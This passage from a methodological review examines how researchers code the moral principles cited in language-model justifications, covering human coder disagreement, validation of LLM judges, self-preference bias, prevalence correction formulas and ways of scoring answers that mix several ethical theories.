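Ren and colleagues tested whether such differences follow a pattern. They trained three versions of BERT to predict the label that each coder gave to each tweet. The first version had no information about the coder. The second had three numbers for each coder, showing how readily that coder marked a foundation's virtue, its vice or neither. The third learned a more detailed adjustment for how each coder read the text. Average F1 rose from 62.6 to 66.8 and then to 72.8, with the largest gains for authority, loyalty and purity. Information about the coders would not have improved the predictions if they had differed only through random slips.

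Some of these patterns are simple. When Ren and colleagues replaced the second version's three learned numbers with a count of how often each coder used each label, it did about equally well. It may therefore have learned largely that some people mark more tweets as moral than others. The coders' habits also varied by foundation. Two coders who both tended to mark harm and avoid marking care had opposite tendencies on fairness.

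Predictable differences between coders are not always legitimate, since a coder who misread the definition of purity and never noticed would be very easy to predict. Some groups of coders also never labelled the same tweets, so part of what looks like a personal habit could reflect the topics a person happened to receive. Ren and colleagues did not have the coders' political views or questionnaire answers, so they couldn't check whether the patterns matched anything known about these people.

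Lo and colleagues had their coders answer a questionnaire about moral foundations before reading comments on six celebrities accused of bad behaviour. The researchers used the answers to divide the 57 coders into two groups. The smaller group, with 16 people, cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. It classed 21% of comments about the writer J.K. Rowling as attacks on her, while the other group classed 13% that way. For the television host Ellen DeGeneres, the two groups were almost identical, at 66% and 67%. Each coder saw only some of the comments, so small differences may reflect which ones they received. The results suggest that a coder's own morality can influence their reading, but not in the same direction for every subject.

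The extent depends on the question. In the same study, alpha was 0.501 when people said whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, but only 0.222 when they rated how acceptable the comment was. Coding a principle should resemble the first task, which is about what the text does, rather than the second, which is about what the coder thinks of it. Instructions should make this explicit, because a coder who thinks merit is a poor reason for paying someone more may be reluctant to record that a model cited merit.

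The two interpretations of disagreement can lead to very different results from the same labels. Suppose three coders read 100 justifications, and each time two choose harm and the third chooses respectfulness. A researcher who takes the majority vote would report that the model cited harm in every case. If the researcher keeps all the labels, harm has 67% of them and respectfulness 33%. The majority vote is right if the third coder misunderstood the instructions, but if the texts support both readings, it removes a principle that one of the three coders found every time.

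Keeping individual labels also has a drawback. The most detailed version of Ren and colleagues' program was best at predicting individual coders' labels but did substantially worse than the plain version at predicting the merged labels. For the merged labels, the researchers combined its predictions for all 23 coders, including many for topics that a given coder had never seen. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a good way to turn such predictions into a single answer, which many uses require.

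Researchers with a few hundred justifications can use a simpler method, which is to show each coder the labels on which the team differed, without saying who chose which, and ask whether they would correct their own. Labels that a coder withdraws were probably slips. If both coders stand by their choices and can point to words in the text that support them, researchers can record both principles. Researchers should still report the agreement from before this step, because only that figure measures how far the coders agreed when working independently.

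## Language models as coders

People can carefully code a few hundred justifications, but a study of language models may produce hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore usually have a language-model judge code most of them and have people check a sample. A judge is fast and doesn't tire, but its labels depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the task. It also tends to repeat its mistakes, which can push every percentage in a study in the same direction.

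### Setting up the task

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) gave their model judges a typical short prompt. They told the model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark each of the five moral foundations true or false for one text, answering in JSON, a format that a program can read. Even a prompt this simple involves several choices.

Researchers have to decide what text to give the judge model. If it sees the moral case as well as the justification, it can work out what "because he is counting on her" refers to, but it may also code a principle that the case suggests and the justification never cites. Including the verdict can also bias the coding. After a verdict such as "push the man off the bridge", the judge may code a utilitarian reason even if the justification doesn't give one. In mirrored cases about politics, researchers can replace party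 names with neutral ones before coding, so that the judge is less likely to interpret one side more charitably.

Categories need to be defined for a model coder as much as for a human one. Skorski and Landowska's prompt named the foundations without defining them, so the judge had to rely on whatever it had learned about the theory. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) show how much the wording of criteria can affect scores. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the criteria a good answer should meet. A judge marks whether a model's answer meets each criterion. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers stayed the same.

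The prompt also determines whether the judge may choose one label, several or none. Some judges instead divide a score among theories, as in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). Offering "none" doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), GPT-4o-mini sorted answers by whether they supported an action, opposed it or abstained in some way. It was right 81% of the time, with an F1 of about 0.88 for both "supports" and "opposes". But it never used the labels for abstaining, and its average F1 across all labels was 0.351, which is what two scores of 0.88 and three zeros would give. A judge of principles that never chose "none" would assign a principle even to texts that offer none.

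Asking the judge to reason before it labels a text does not reliably help. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that it made judges worse in 45% of their comparisons, whereas showing judges four labelled examples helped nearly all of them. Skorski and Landowska found no significant difference. The reasoning gives the researcher something to inspect, but it may not be what led to the judge's answer. It is more useful to ask for the words that support each label, as Trager and colleagues asked their human coders to do, because a program can check that those words appear in the text.

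Finally, a program has to turn the judge's output into data. If the judge writes "care" instead of "care/harm", a poorly written program may record the foundation as absent. Refusals cause a similar problem. When Skorski and Landowska sent tweets to one commercial service, its content filter rejected about 10% of them for abusive or sexual language, though filters affected less than 1% for the models in their published results. Counting rejected tweets as "no foundation" would understate the moral content of the angriest ones.

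### Consistent mistakes

Researchers often run a judge twice and report how often its labels match. This measures reliability, not validity. Suppose a judge is given the sentence "Give her the larger share, after everything she has done for the group" 100 times and labels it "gratitude" every time. If the writer meant that she had earned the money, all 100 labels are wrong. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, makes a judge's labels more consistent but not more accurate.

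When Becker and colleagues asked models whether German passages moralised, the least accurate models gave the most consistent answers across different prompts. Asking for explanations made the models agree with one another more but did not improve their overall accuracy. Consistency across prompts and agreement between models are therefore both weak evidence of validity.

Comparing model coders can show whether a finding depends on one of them. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) coded the values in models' judgments with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also repeated the coding, ran it at temperature 0, and tried GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose developer had no other part in the experiment. People checked 100 judgments. The values overlapped more when models agreed on a verdict (0.40 to 0.48) than when they disagreed (0.25 to 0.30). This finding didn't depend on which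 model did the coding, but only the human check could reveal a mistake that all the model coders shared.

### Accuracy on moral foundations

Skorski and Landowska published two comparisons of language models with human coders in the summer of 2025, and the results were almost opposite. Both used the Twitter and Reddit collections of human-coded posts and tested Claude Sonnet 4.

In the earlier study, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) also trained a smaller classifier, DeBERTa, on thousands of human-coded posts. It beat the language models on every foundation. On Reddit, its F1 was 0.54 for loyalty, against 0.40 for Claude, and 0.44 for sanctity (another name for purity), against 0.33. The language models missed loyalty and sanctity most often.

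Much of the classifier's advantage came from training on the same kind of text it was tested on. When a version that had not been trained on Reddit text was tested on it, it scored 0.39 for loyalty, slightly below Claude, and 0.62 for care, about the same as Claude. A classifier trained on tweets is likely to show a similar drop when applied to models' justifications.

A longer prompt that pressed for more labels changed the kind of mistake. On Twitter, the share of sanctity posts that Claude missed fell from 65% to 42%, but the share of other posts that it wrongly labelled "sanctity" rose from 10% to 22%. (The paper's Reddit results for this prompt are identical for two different models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, so one set is probably a copying error.)

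A month later, Skorski and Landowska reported that language models missed far less moral content than human coders did. Averaged over the foundations and collections, models missed 19.4% and humans 52.7%, but models had a somewhat higher false alarm rate (16.1% against 10.1%). The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's results on Reddit in the two studies.

| Foundation | Missed, July | Missed, August | False alarms, July | False alarms, August |
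|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |

The main difference was the definition of a correct label. In July, a post was counted as expressing loyalty if any coder had said it did. In August, a statistical model estimated how often each coder made mistakes and used those estimates to work out which labels were probably right.

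The standard for deciding which posts express a foundation can greatly change how many a judge appears to miss. Suppose three people code 100 posts. All three mark loyalty in the same 10 posts, and only one marks it in another 30. A judge marks the first 10 posts and 5 of the other 30. If one coder's mark is enough, 40 posts express loyalty and the judge missed 25 of them, or 63%. If a majority is required, 10 posts express loyalty and the judge missed none. The July standard would make judges look worst on the foundations that coders disagree about most. On Twitter these were authority, sanctity and loyalty, which had the lowest agreement scores (PABAK) in the August study. On Reddit the same three had the highest scores, so disagreement between coders is a less certain explanation there.

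The August standard has its own weakness. The statistical model treated the language model as one more coder, so Claude's labels helped decide which labels counted as correct. With only a few people coding each post, this could have made Claude look more accurate than it was. The examples also leave some doubt about Claude's labels. Claude marked all five foundations in a comment condemning a therapist for breaking a patient's confidence, and explained "sanctity" by saying the comment treated confidentiality as sacred. The comment called the breach immoral and disrespectful, which is not quite the same. However, an independent expert agreed with the models on most of the disputed posts that Skorski and Landowska selected.

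Care is the safest foundation to leave to a model judge, since Claude found it fairly well by either standard. Loyalty and sanctity need more checking. Even in the August study, Claude missed 45% of the loyalty and 36% of the sanctity in news articles, compared with 9% of the care.

Trager and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did poorly on moral foundations, often scoring below 0.35, although they recognised hate speech well in four languages, with an F1 of up to 0.84. In three of the languages the correct labels came from one person, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. All the language models in these studies have since been superseded, so a researcher using a current model will have to measure its accuracy again.

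### Self-labels

A researcher can ask a model which theory it applied instead of using a separate judge. Sai Sourabh Madur did this in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, with five models and 100 scenarios. The scenarios included trolley problems, taboos, current policy disputes, and sets of cases that differed only in wording or in details about the people involved. Each model answered with its reasoning mode off (or at its minimum) and then on. It gave a verdict, a confidence rating, a short justification and a one-sentence principle, and labeled the theory it had applied as utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other.

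Madur made each request three times and compared the most common answers with reasoning off to those with reasoning on. The last two columns of the table come from a separate check that compared self-labels with the models' reasoning text.

| Model | Self-label changed | Verdict changed | Reasoning texts with cue words | Self-label matched cue words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 1% | 25 of 286 | 24% |
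| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 1% | 264 of 265 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 6% | 91 of 200 | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 9% | 296 of 296 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19% | 8% | 298 of 298 | 92% |

Self-labels changed more often than verdicts in every model. Madur concludes that reasoning changes a justification's label more often than it changes the verdict, but some of these changes may have nothing to do with reasoning. When a model received the same request three times with the same settings, its self-label varied in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and its verdict varied in 0 to 7. Taking the most common of three answers removes only part of this noise. Madur would have needed to compare two sets of three requests made with the same settings to separate the noise from the effect of reasoning. Self-labels also have more ways to change, since there are six possible labels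 and only two possible verdicts.

Many of the label changes cancelled out, so most of the relabelling doesn't show up in the totals. No model's overall share of utilitarian or deontological labels moved by more than about five percentage points, and none of these shifts was statistically significant.

A stable self-label can also omit part of a justification. All five models called themselves utilitarian when they approved of diverting a trolley to kill one worker instead of five. But GPT-5.5 also gave a deontological reason, that the one worker was not being used as a means in the same direct way as in other versions of the problem.

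To check the models' labels against their reasoning, Madur assigned each reasoning text to the theory with the most cue words. The match was above 90% for two models and 90% for a third, but this is weaker support than it seems. The prompt listed the six theories and asked for one, so a model that wrote "this is utilitarian" while planning its answer would match its own label whatever its argument was. The low figure for Claude is no more informative, because it represents about six matches among the 25 texts that contained any cue words. The texts also differ in kind, since some companies release the full reasoning and others only a summary. A model that chose "other" could never match, because that label had no cue words.

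Madur calls the check exploratory and advises against trusting self-labels without independent validation. Researchers can still collect these labels, but should remove them from the text before anyone else codes it.

### Checking a judge against people

To validate a judge, researchers compare its labels with those of people who have coded the same texts without seeing its answers. The sample needs to include every model under study and enough examples of every label. Even 100 texts can be too few. *Less Is Moral* (2026) tested a trained classifier on 100 tweets, chosen to cover all the foundations it had predicted. After three people had coded the tweets, there were only two examples of fairness and five of loyalty. With two examples, the classifier can only find 0%, 50% or 100% of them, which is too coarse a measure of how well it detects fairness. The MoralLens sample of 64 responses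 had the same problem.

It helps to check extra texts that the judge has given a rare label, but the researcher must then weight the results. Suppose a judge labels 100 of 1,000 justifications "gratitude". People check 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900, and find gratitude in 40 of the first group and 2 of the second. Each checked text in the first group stands for 2 texts and each in the second for 18, so the judge found about 80 cases and missed about 36, which means it found about 69% of them. Without weighting, the estimate would be 40 of 42, or 95%.

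Here too, agreement depends on how detailed the categories are. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), people and a judge labeling models' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.90 when there were two categories, but only 0.35 to 0.45 when there were five. People also disagree with each other about such labels, so it's hard to know what score is good enough. In the same study, two people who coded 59 verdicts had a kappa of 0.59 with each other and an average of 0.41 with the judge.

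Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test turns this comparison into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts:

1. Set one coder aside.
2. For each text, see whether the judge or that coder agrees better with the remaining coders. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the coder, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
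4. Repeat this for every coder, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the coders.

The recommended allowance is 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders and 0.10 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge does better than one coder on 10 texts, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. It is at least as good on 85% of the texts, and the coder on 90%. The differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.5, so with an allowance of 0.20:

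t = (0.90 − 0.85 − 0.20) / (0.5 / √100) = −3

This is a clear win for the judge. With an allowance of 0.10, t is −1 and the judge does not win. The same labels can therefore win when the human coders are experts but not when they are crowd workers, because experts cost more and so the allowance is larger.

At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, but results varied within datasets. When models rated emotional support for young people, all of them did well on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects. A model that codes principles could likewise pass overall but fail on loyalty, so researchers should also run the test for each label that matters to their conclusions.

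The test requires the same people to code all the texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

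About 100 texts were often enough. Model judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of up to five prompts for each judge. On Scruples, a collection of moral judgments, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.38. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.45, while replacing one with Qwen3-14B lowered it to 0.10.

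Omar and colleagues advise using their test only if people's alpha is at least 0.2. When people barely agree, the test permits a large loss, and in simulations a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1. Both tests also take human agreement as the standard, so a judge can pass by making the same mistakes as the people.

### Judges and their own model family

A judge may treat text from its own model family differently, which would distort any comparison between models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the effect.

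When measuring whether a model favors its own family's answers, it is important to compare its scores with those of outside judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four model families judge pairs of answers, though no model judged its own. They compared the scores that different judges gave the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a score of 0.620, and the other judges gave them 0.544, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi also favored its own family, and the differences for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. If we instead compare each judge's preference for its own family with its preference for the others, Qwen seems strongly biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), but this measure mostly reflects quality because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

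These judges chose which answer was better, not which principle it cited, so the size of the bias may differ when models code principles, but researchers can use the same method to test for it. They can take justifications written by one model family and compare how often a judge from that family and judges from other families find "save the most lives" in them. If the same-family judge finds it in 40% and the others in 30%, human coders should code some of the texts on which the judges disagree.

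### Correcting how often a label appears

A judge that makes known mistakes can still give a good estimate of how common a principle is. The correction uses two rates from the human-coded sample. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the principle that the judge labels correctly (another name for recall), and specificity is the share of texts without it that the judge correctly leaves unlabelled. The judge's labels consist of correct ones and false alarms:

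observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags "keep promises" in 24% of justifications. The true share is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. Of 1,000 justifications, 200 cite the principle. The judge correctly flags 160 of these and wrongly flags 80 others, for a total of 240.

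The sample provides only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so the corrected share needs a margin of error that includes their uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two peer reviews made the same point, a task much like comparing two justifications. The judge's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and randomly varying both rates to reflect their sampling error.

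The correction works badly when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. An error of 2 points in the observed share becomes about 3 points if the denominator is 0.70, but 20 points if it is 0.10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge's denominator was only 0.09 for one model's biology answers, with zero inside the margin of error.

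The formula can give impossible results when a label is rare. If the judge above found a principle in only 5% of texts, the formula would give −7%, because the judge's false alarms alone should have produced more labels than that. A negative result usually means the estimate of specificity is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one catalogue of films from only three human labels, and three of its four corrected figures were negative.

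An observed share of zero is no easier to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no faults in one set of conversations, although it generally caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. Its zero therefore gives almost no information about how many faults there were. The formula also needs the sensitivity and the observed share to be measured at the same level, but here the sensitivity was for types of fault and the observed share was for single turns in a conversation. For the same reason, a judge's sensitivity for "fairness" can't correct its count of "reward merit".

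The most serious problem for comparisons is that a judge's error rates may differ between models. Suppose two models both cite "keep promises" in 20% of their justifications. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for the first model but 0.60 for the second, whose justifications word the principle less directly, and its specificity is 0.90 for both. The judge will report 24% for the first model and 20% for the second. If the researcher measured the error rates only on the first model and used them for both, the corrected shares would be 20% and 14%, widening the false gap from 4 percentage points to 6. Fiedler found a worse case in the biology questions, where shared error rates made the more accurate model look reliably less accurate. The same problem can arise between the two versions of a mirrored case if the judge codes one party's justifications more accurately than the other's.

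The remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each model and version. A method called PPI++ then tends to be more stable than the formula. It starts with the share of sampled texts in which people found a principle, then adds the judge's share for all texts minus its share for the sample. If people found a principle in 22% of the sample, and the judge found it in 26% of the sample and 24% of all texts, the full adjustment gives 22 + (24 − 26), or 20%. The method shrinks this adjustment when the judge's labels predict people's labels poorly.

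Neither method corrects individual labels. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false alarms and missed 16 cases, but these errors partly cancelled out and shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. To tell whether a model changed its principle between two particular cases, a researcher needs both labels to be right, and a corrected percentage can't show whether they are.

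## Justifications that cite several principles

Even a coder who makes no mistakes has a choice to make when a justification cites more than one principle. Suppose a model has to say which of two groups a self-driving car should spare:

- J: "Save the three cyclists. More people survive that way, each of them matters as much as either pedestrian, and the pedestrians were crossing illegally."

Suppose a justification, J, cites the number of lives, then equality, then the law. A coder can choose the principle that seems most important, list all three, or divide a fixed number of points among them. Depending on the method, the coder may classify J as purely consequentialist, evenly balanced or mostly deontological.

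### One label, several labels or points

Giving each justification one label is simplest, but it hides any principle that usually comes second. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, models picked one of six labels for their own answers, and "utilitarian" and "deontological" made up at least 75% of the labels in every model family. These figures don't show how often the models appealed to care, because a model could mention care in every answer and never choose that label if another principle always mattered slightly more.

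It can also be unclear which principle is the main one. In one published MoralLens response, a model had to choose between two homeless people and two executives. It wrote that nothing justified preferring either group and that a coin flip would be best. It then chose the homeless people because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge listed equality first and disadvantage second. A coder who kept only the first label would record equality, which gives no reason to choose the homeless people, and omit disadvantage, which decided the choice. Instructions for choosing one label should therefore specify whether to record the principle discussed most or the one that decides the verdict.

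Listing several labels avoids this loss but gives coders more ways to disagree. This may partly explain why Machidon and colleagues found more agreement on single grounds than on lists of duties.

A judge can also answer yes or no for each label separately, as the judge in *MoReBench* (2025) does for each criterion. This makes it less likely to stop after the first obvious label, but its answers don't show which principle the justification relies on most.

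Scoring each principle with points is meant to record how much weight it carries in a justification. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, had a judge score a model's explanations in six languages on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages (0.38 to 0.56), and deontology had the largest in Hindi (0.38). An expert also scored 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations. The judge's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.07 per theory in English and 0.14 in Hindi.

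The researchers call these errors low, but small errors are easy to achieve when most scores are small. Suppose the ten scores for a text add up to 1, and the correct scores are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with zero for the other five theories. A coder who gave every theory 0.1 without reading the text would be off by 0.10 on average. The judge's average error was smaller than that in English but larger in Hindi, the only language where deontology came first.

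### Five ways to count a list of labels

A researcher who has listed several labels still has to turn them into totals. Samway and colleagues asked their judge to put the most relevant label first, and their appendix compares five counting rules:

- *Equal:* every label counts as 1.
- *Uniform:* each response has one vote, which its labels share equally.
- *First bias:* the first label gets half the vote, and the others share the rest.
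- *Inverse rank:* the first label counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on.
- *First only:* the first label counts as 1 and the others as 0.

In MoralLens, "most lives" is consequentialist, while equality and law are deontological. With inverse-rank weights, J's index is:

(1 − 1/2 − 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.09

The table gives J's index under each rule. The last column adds J's weights to those of a second response that cites only "most lives", assuming that a response's only label gets the whole vote.

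| Rule | Weights of J's labels | J alone | J and the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| First bias | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Inverse rank | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| First only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The equal and uniform rules give the same result for J alone but different results for the pair, because the equal rule gives J three votes and the second response one. Models that list many considerations therefore count for more under the equal rule. Similarly, coders who mark many duties count for more in the shares that Machidon and colleagues calculated.

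Despite its name, the first-bias rule gives the first label no advantage when a response has exactly two labels, because each gets half the vote. Two-label responses are probably common, since MoralLens responses averaged 1.72 labels.

Samway and colleagues chose inverse rank because they had asked the judge to order its labels. That is reasonable, but it makes the index depend on the order being right. If the judge had listed equality before the number of lives, J would have scored −0.45 instead of 0.09. The students' check of the judge doesn't show how often it gets the order wrong, because precision and recall ignore order. The rule also gives the second label half the weight of the first, whether the text treats the two as equally important or mentions the second only in passing.

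If a model looks more consequentialist in one set of cases than in another under both the equal rule and the first-only rule, the difference probably doesn't come from how the principles were counted.

### Points for each step of reasoning

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An use points to track the theories a model draws on within a single answer. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each judged about 1,200 short cases from three existing datasets. The models reasoned in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment.

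A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five theories for each of the 14,384 steps. Three were Kant's deontology, Bentham's act utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics. The other two, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism and David Gauthier's contractarianism, explain morality through agreement. Scanlon appeals to principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and Gauthier to rules that self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

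The researchers define the dominant theory at each step as the one with the most points, and count a switch whenever it changes from one step to the next. It changed in 55 to 58% of transitions, depending on the model. Only 16 to 18% of answers had the same dominant theory throughout.

Some of these switches may come from the prompt, because each step set a different task. Asking a model to consider intentions encourages it to discuss character, and asking it to consider several perspectives encourages it to compare how people would fare. The researchers had removed words such as "duties" and "consequences" from the instructions, but utilitarianism still had the highest average score at the third step in all three models. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may have contributed.

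The points depend on what a text says. In all three models, deontology most often scored highest on cases from a dataset on duties, and virtue ethics on cases about character. When the researchers told the models to reason only as utilitarians, the judge gave utilitarianism an average of 76.5 points. The judge can therefore detect a one-sided text, so the more even scores in the main study probably reflect answers that really were mixed.

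### Near-ties

A count of switches is least reliable for mixed answers. With five theories, the leading theory can have as few as 20 points. Its median score was 35, and it had more than 50 points in only 8.1% of steps. A theory leading with 35 points could be 18 points ahead of the next one or level with it, and a switch counts the same in both cases.

One of the published examples shows how much this can matter. GPT-5 was considering whether it is acceptable for a woman to receive a bonus after proving that a mistake was not her fault. The judge divided the points as follows:

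| Step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The researchers present this answer as unstable, with a switch at every transition. Virtue ethics led at the first and last steps, tied with deontology at the second, and was one point behind utilitarianism at the third. If the tie had gone to virtue ethics and the judge had moved one point from utilitarianism to virtue ethics, the answer would have had no switches.

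Huang, Kwak and An print the scores for 18 answers, which have 72 steps in total, and 12 of those steps have a tie for the top score. The results are consistent with giving each tie to whichever of the tied theories is listed first, usually deontology. If so, reordering the list would change the number of switches.

Nine of the 18 answers are examples of instability, and together they contain 27 switches. In 24 of these switches, the leader was ahead by five points or less in at least one of the two steps. The researchers chose these answers as illustrations, so the proportion may be lower in the full set.

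Ties can hide a switch between principles as well as create one. In an answer about a woman who is angry with her depressed husband, deontology led at the first step and then tied with utilitarianism at the other three. The researchers count this answer as stable, but they would have counted a switch if they had broken the ties in favor of utilitarianism.

A better measure of change would use all five scores:

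points moved = half the sum of the changes in the scores, ignoring signs

In Qwen's answer about a cashier whose coworker wants to chat, the scores went from 25, 30, 15, 15 and 15 to 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10. Only 10 points moved, but the answer counts as a switch from utilitarianism to deontology. In Llama's answer about joking with a grieving friend, the scores went from 10, 60, 10, 15 and 5 to 20, 25, 20, 20 and 15. Although 35 points moved, utilitarianism still had the highest score, so the answer does not count as a switch.

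Researchers who need a single leading principle for each step can require a minimum lead, such as 10 points, and label steps with a smaller lead "mixed". They should choose the minimum by running the judge several times on the same steps. If its scores often vary by five points from run to run, a five-point lead is weak evidence that one principle outranks the others.

The paper also reports that the spread of points, measured by entropy, was 93 to 94% of the maximum, and interprets this as genuine engagement with several theories rather than noise. But a judge that gave every theory 20 points without reading anything would reach 100%. The test with utilitarian instructions is better evidence, because it shows the judge doesn't always spread its points.

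### A second set of theories

The researchers rescored the answers with broader categories (consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract) to check whether the findings depended on the label scheme. The table shows the theory with the highest average score at each step, first under the original scheme and then under the broader one.

| Step | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
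| 1 | Deontology / deontology | Virtue / deontology | Deontology / deontology |
| 2 | Deontology / virtue | Virtue / virtue | Virtue / virtue |
| 3 | Utilitarianism / consequentialism | Utilitarianism / consequentialism | Utilitarianism / consequentialism |
| 4 | Deontology / deontology | Virtue / consequentialism | Utilitarianism / consequentialism |

Treating utilitarianism and consequentialism as the same changes the leader in 3 of the 12 cells. The paper calls the results qualitatively similar, and the move towards outcomes at the third step appears under both schemes. But the scheme can affect when the leader changes. GPT-5's average leader changes between the first two steps only under the broader scheme, while Llama's changes between the last two steps only under the original one.

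We can't attribute these differences to the categories alone, because the scoring format changed too. Under the broader scheme, each theory had its own score from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average scores at the third step add up to about 306, so the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total.

Scoring each theory separately can show that a model added one kind of reasoning without reducing another. Between GPT-5's first and third steps, the average score for deontology barely changed (68.7 and 68.1), while the average for consequentialism rose from 55.1 to 76.2. If a judge has only 100 points to divide, it has to take points from deontology to credit the additional discussion of outcomes, so the model can appear to have given up one theory for another.

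### Contractualism and contractarianism

Splitting points between similar theories can also change which theory leads. In Qwen's answer about whether a singer owes all her fans a permanent discount, the first step gave utilitarianism 35 points, contractualism 30 and contractarianism 20. Utilitarianism led, but if the scheme had combined the two theories of agreement into one category, that category would have led with 50 points.

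Huang, Kwak and An told the models to reason with only one of the five theories, to test how well the theories could be separated. They used 90 cases and the same judge.

| Theory the model was told to use | Steps in which it led | Transitions with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 95.8% | 10.8% |
| Deontology | 97.5% | 6.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 97.3% | 8.3% |
| Contractualism | 82.7% | 35.1% |
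| Contractarianism | 81.4% | 43.3% |

When GPT-5 was supposed to use only contractarianism, the judge still gave about 21 points each to contractualism and utilitarianism. Qwen's results were similar, while Llama kept to contractarianism much better. The researchers conclude that most of the models have trouble separating the theories. The judge may have the same trouble, and because one judge scored all the texts, we can't tell from this test how much of the confusion came from the judge and how much from the models. Llama's results show that the judge can recognise contractarianism when a text expresses it clearly.

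The definition of a theory can also change within one study. In an earlier pilot, a different judge chose one label for the last step of 1,799 answers from six OpenAI models. Contractualism was the most common label, at 35.5%. In the main study, it was the leading theory throughout only 28 of 3,596 answers. The pilot and the main study used different models, formats and definitions of contractualism. The pilot described it as prioritising relationships, empathy and the protection of vulnerable people, which the paper acknowledges is closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's theory.

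### Checking the points against people

Three graduate research assistants with some training in ethics checked the judge. Each completed 30 items in each of three tasks, with 20 of the items shared by all three assistants.

In one task they divided 100 points among the five theories, as the judge had done. The researchers compared the two sets of scores with cosine similarity, which treats each set as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

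cosine similarity = sum of the products of matching scores / (length of the first set × length of the second)

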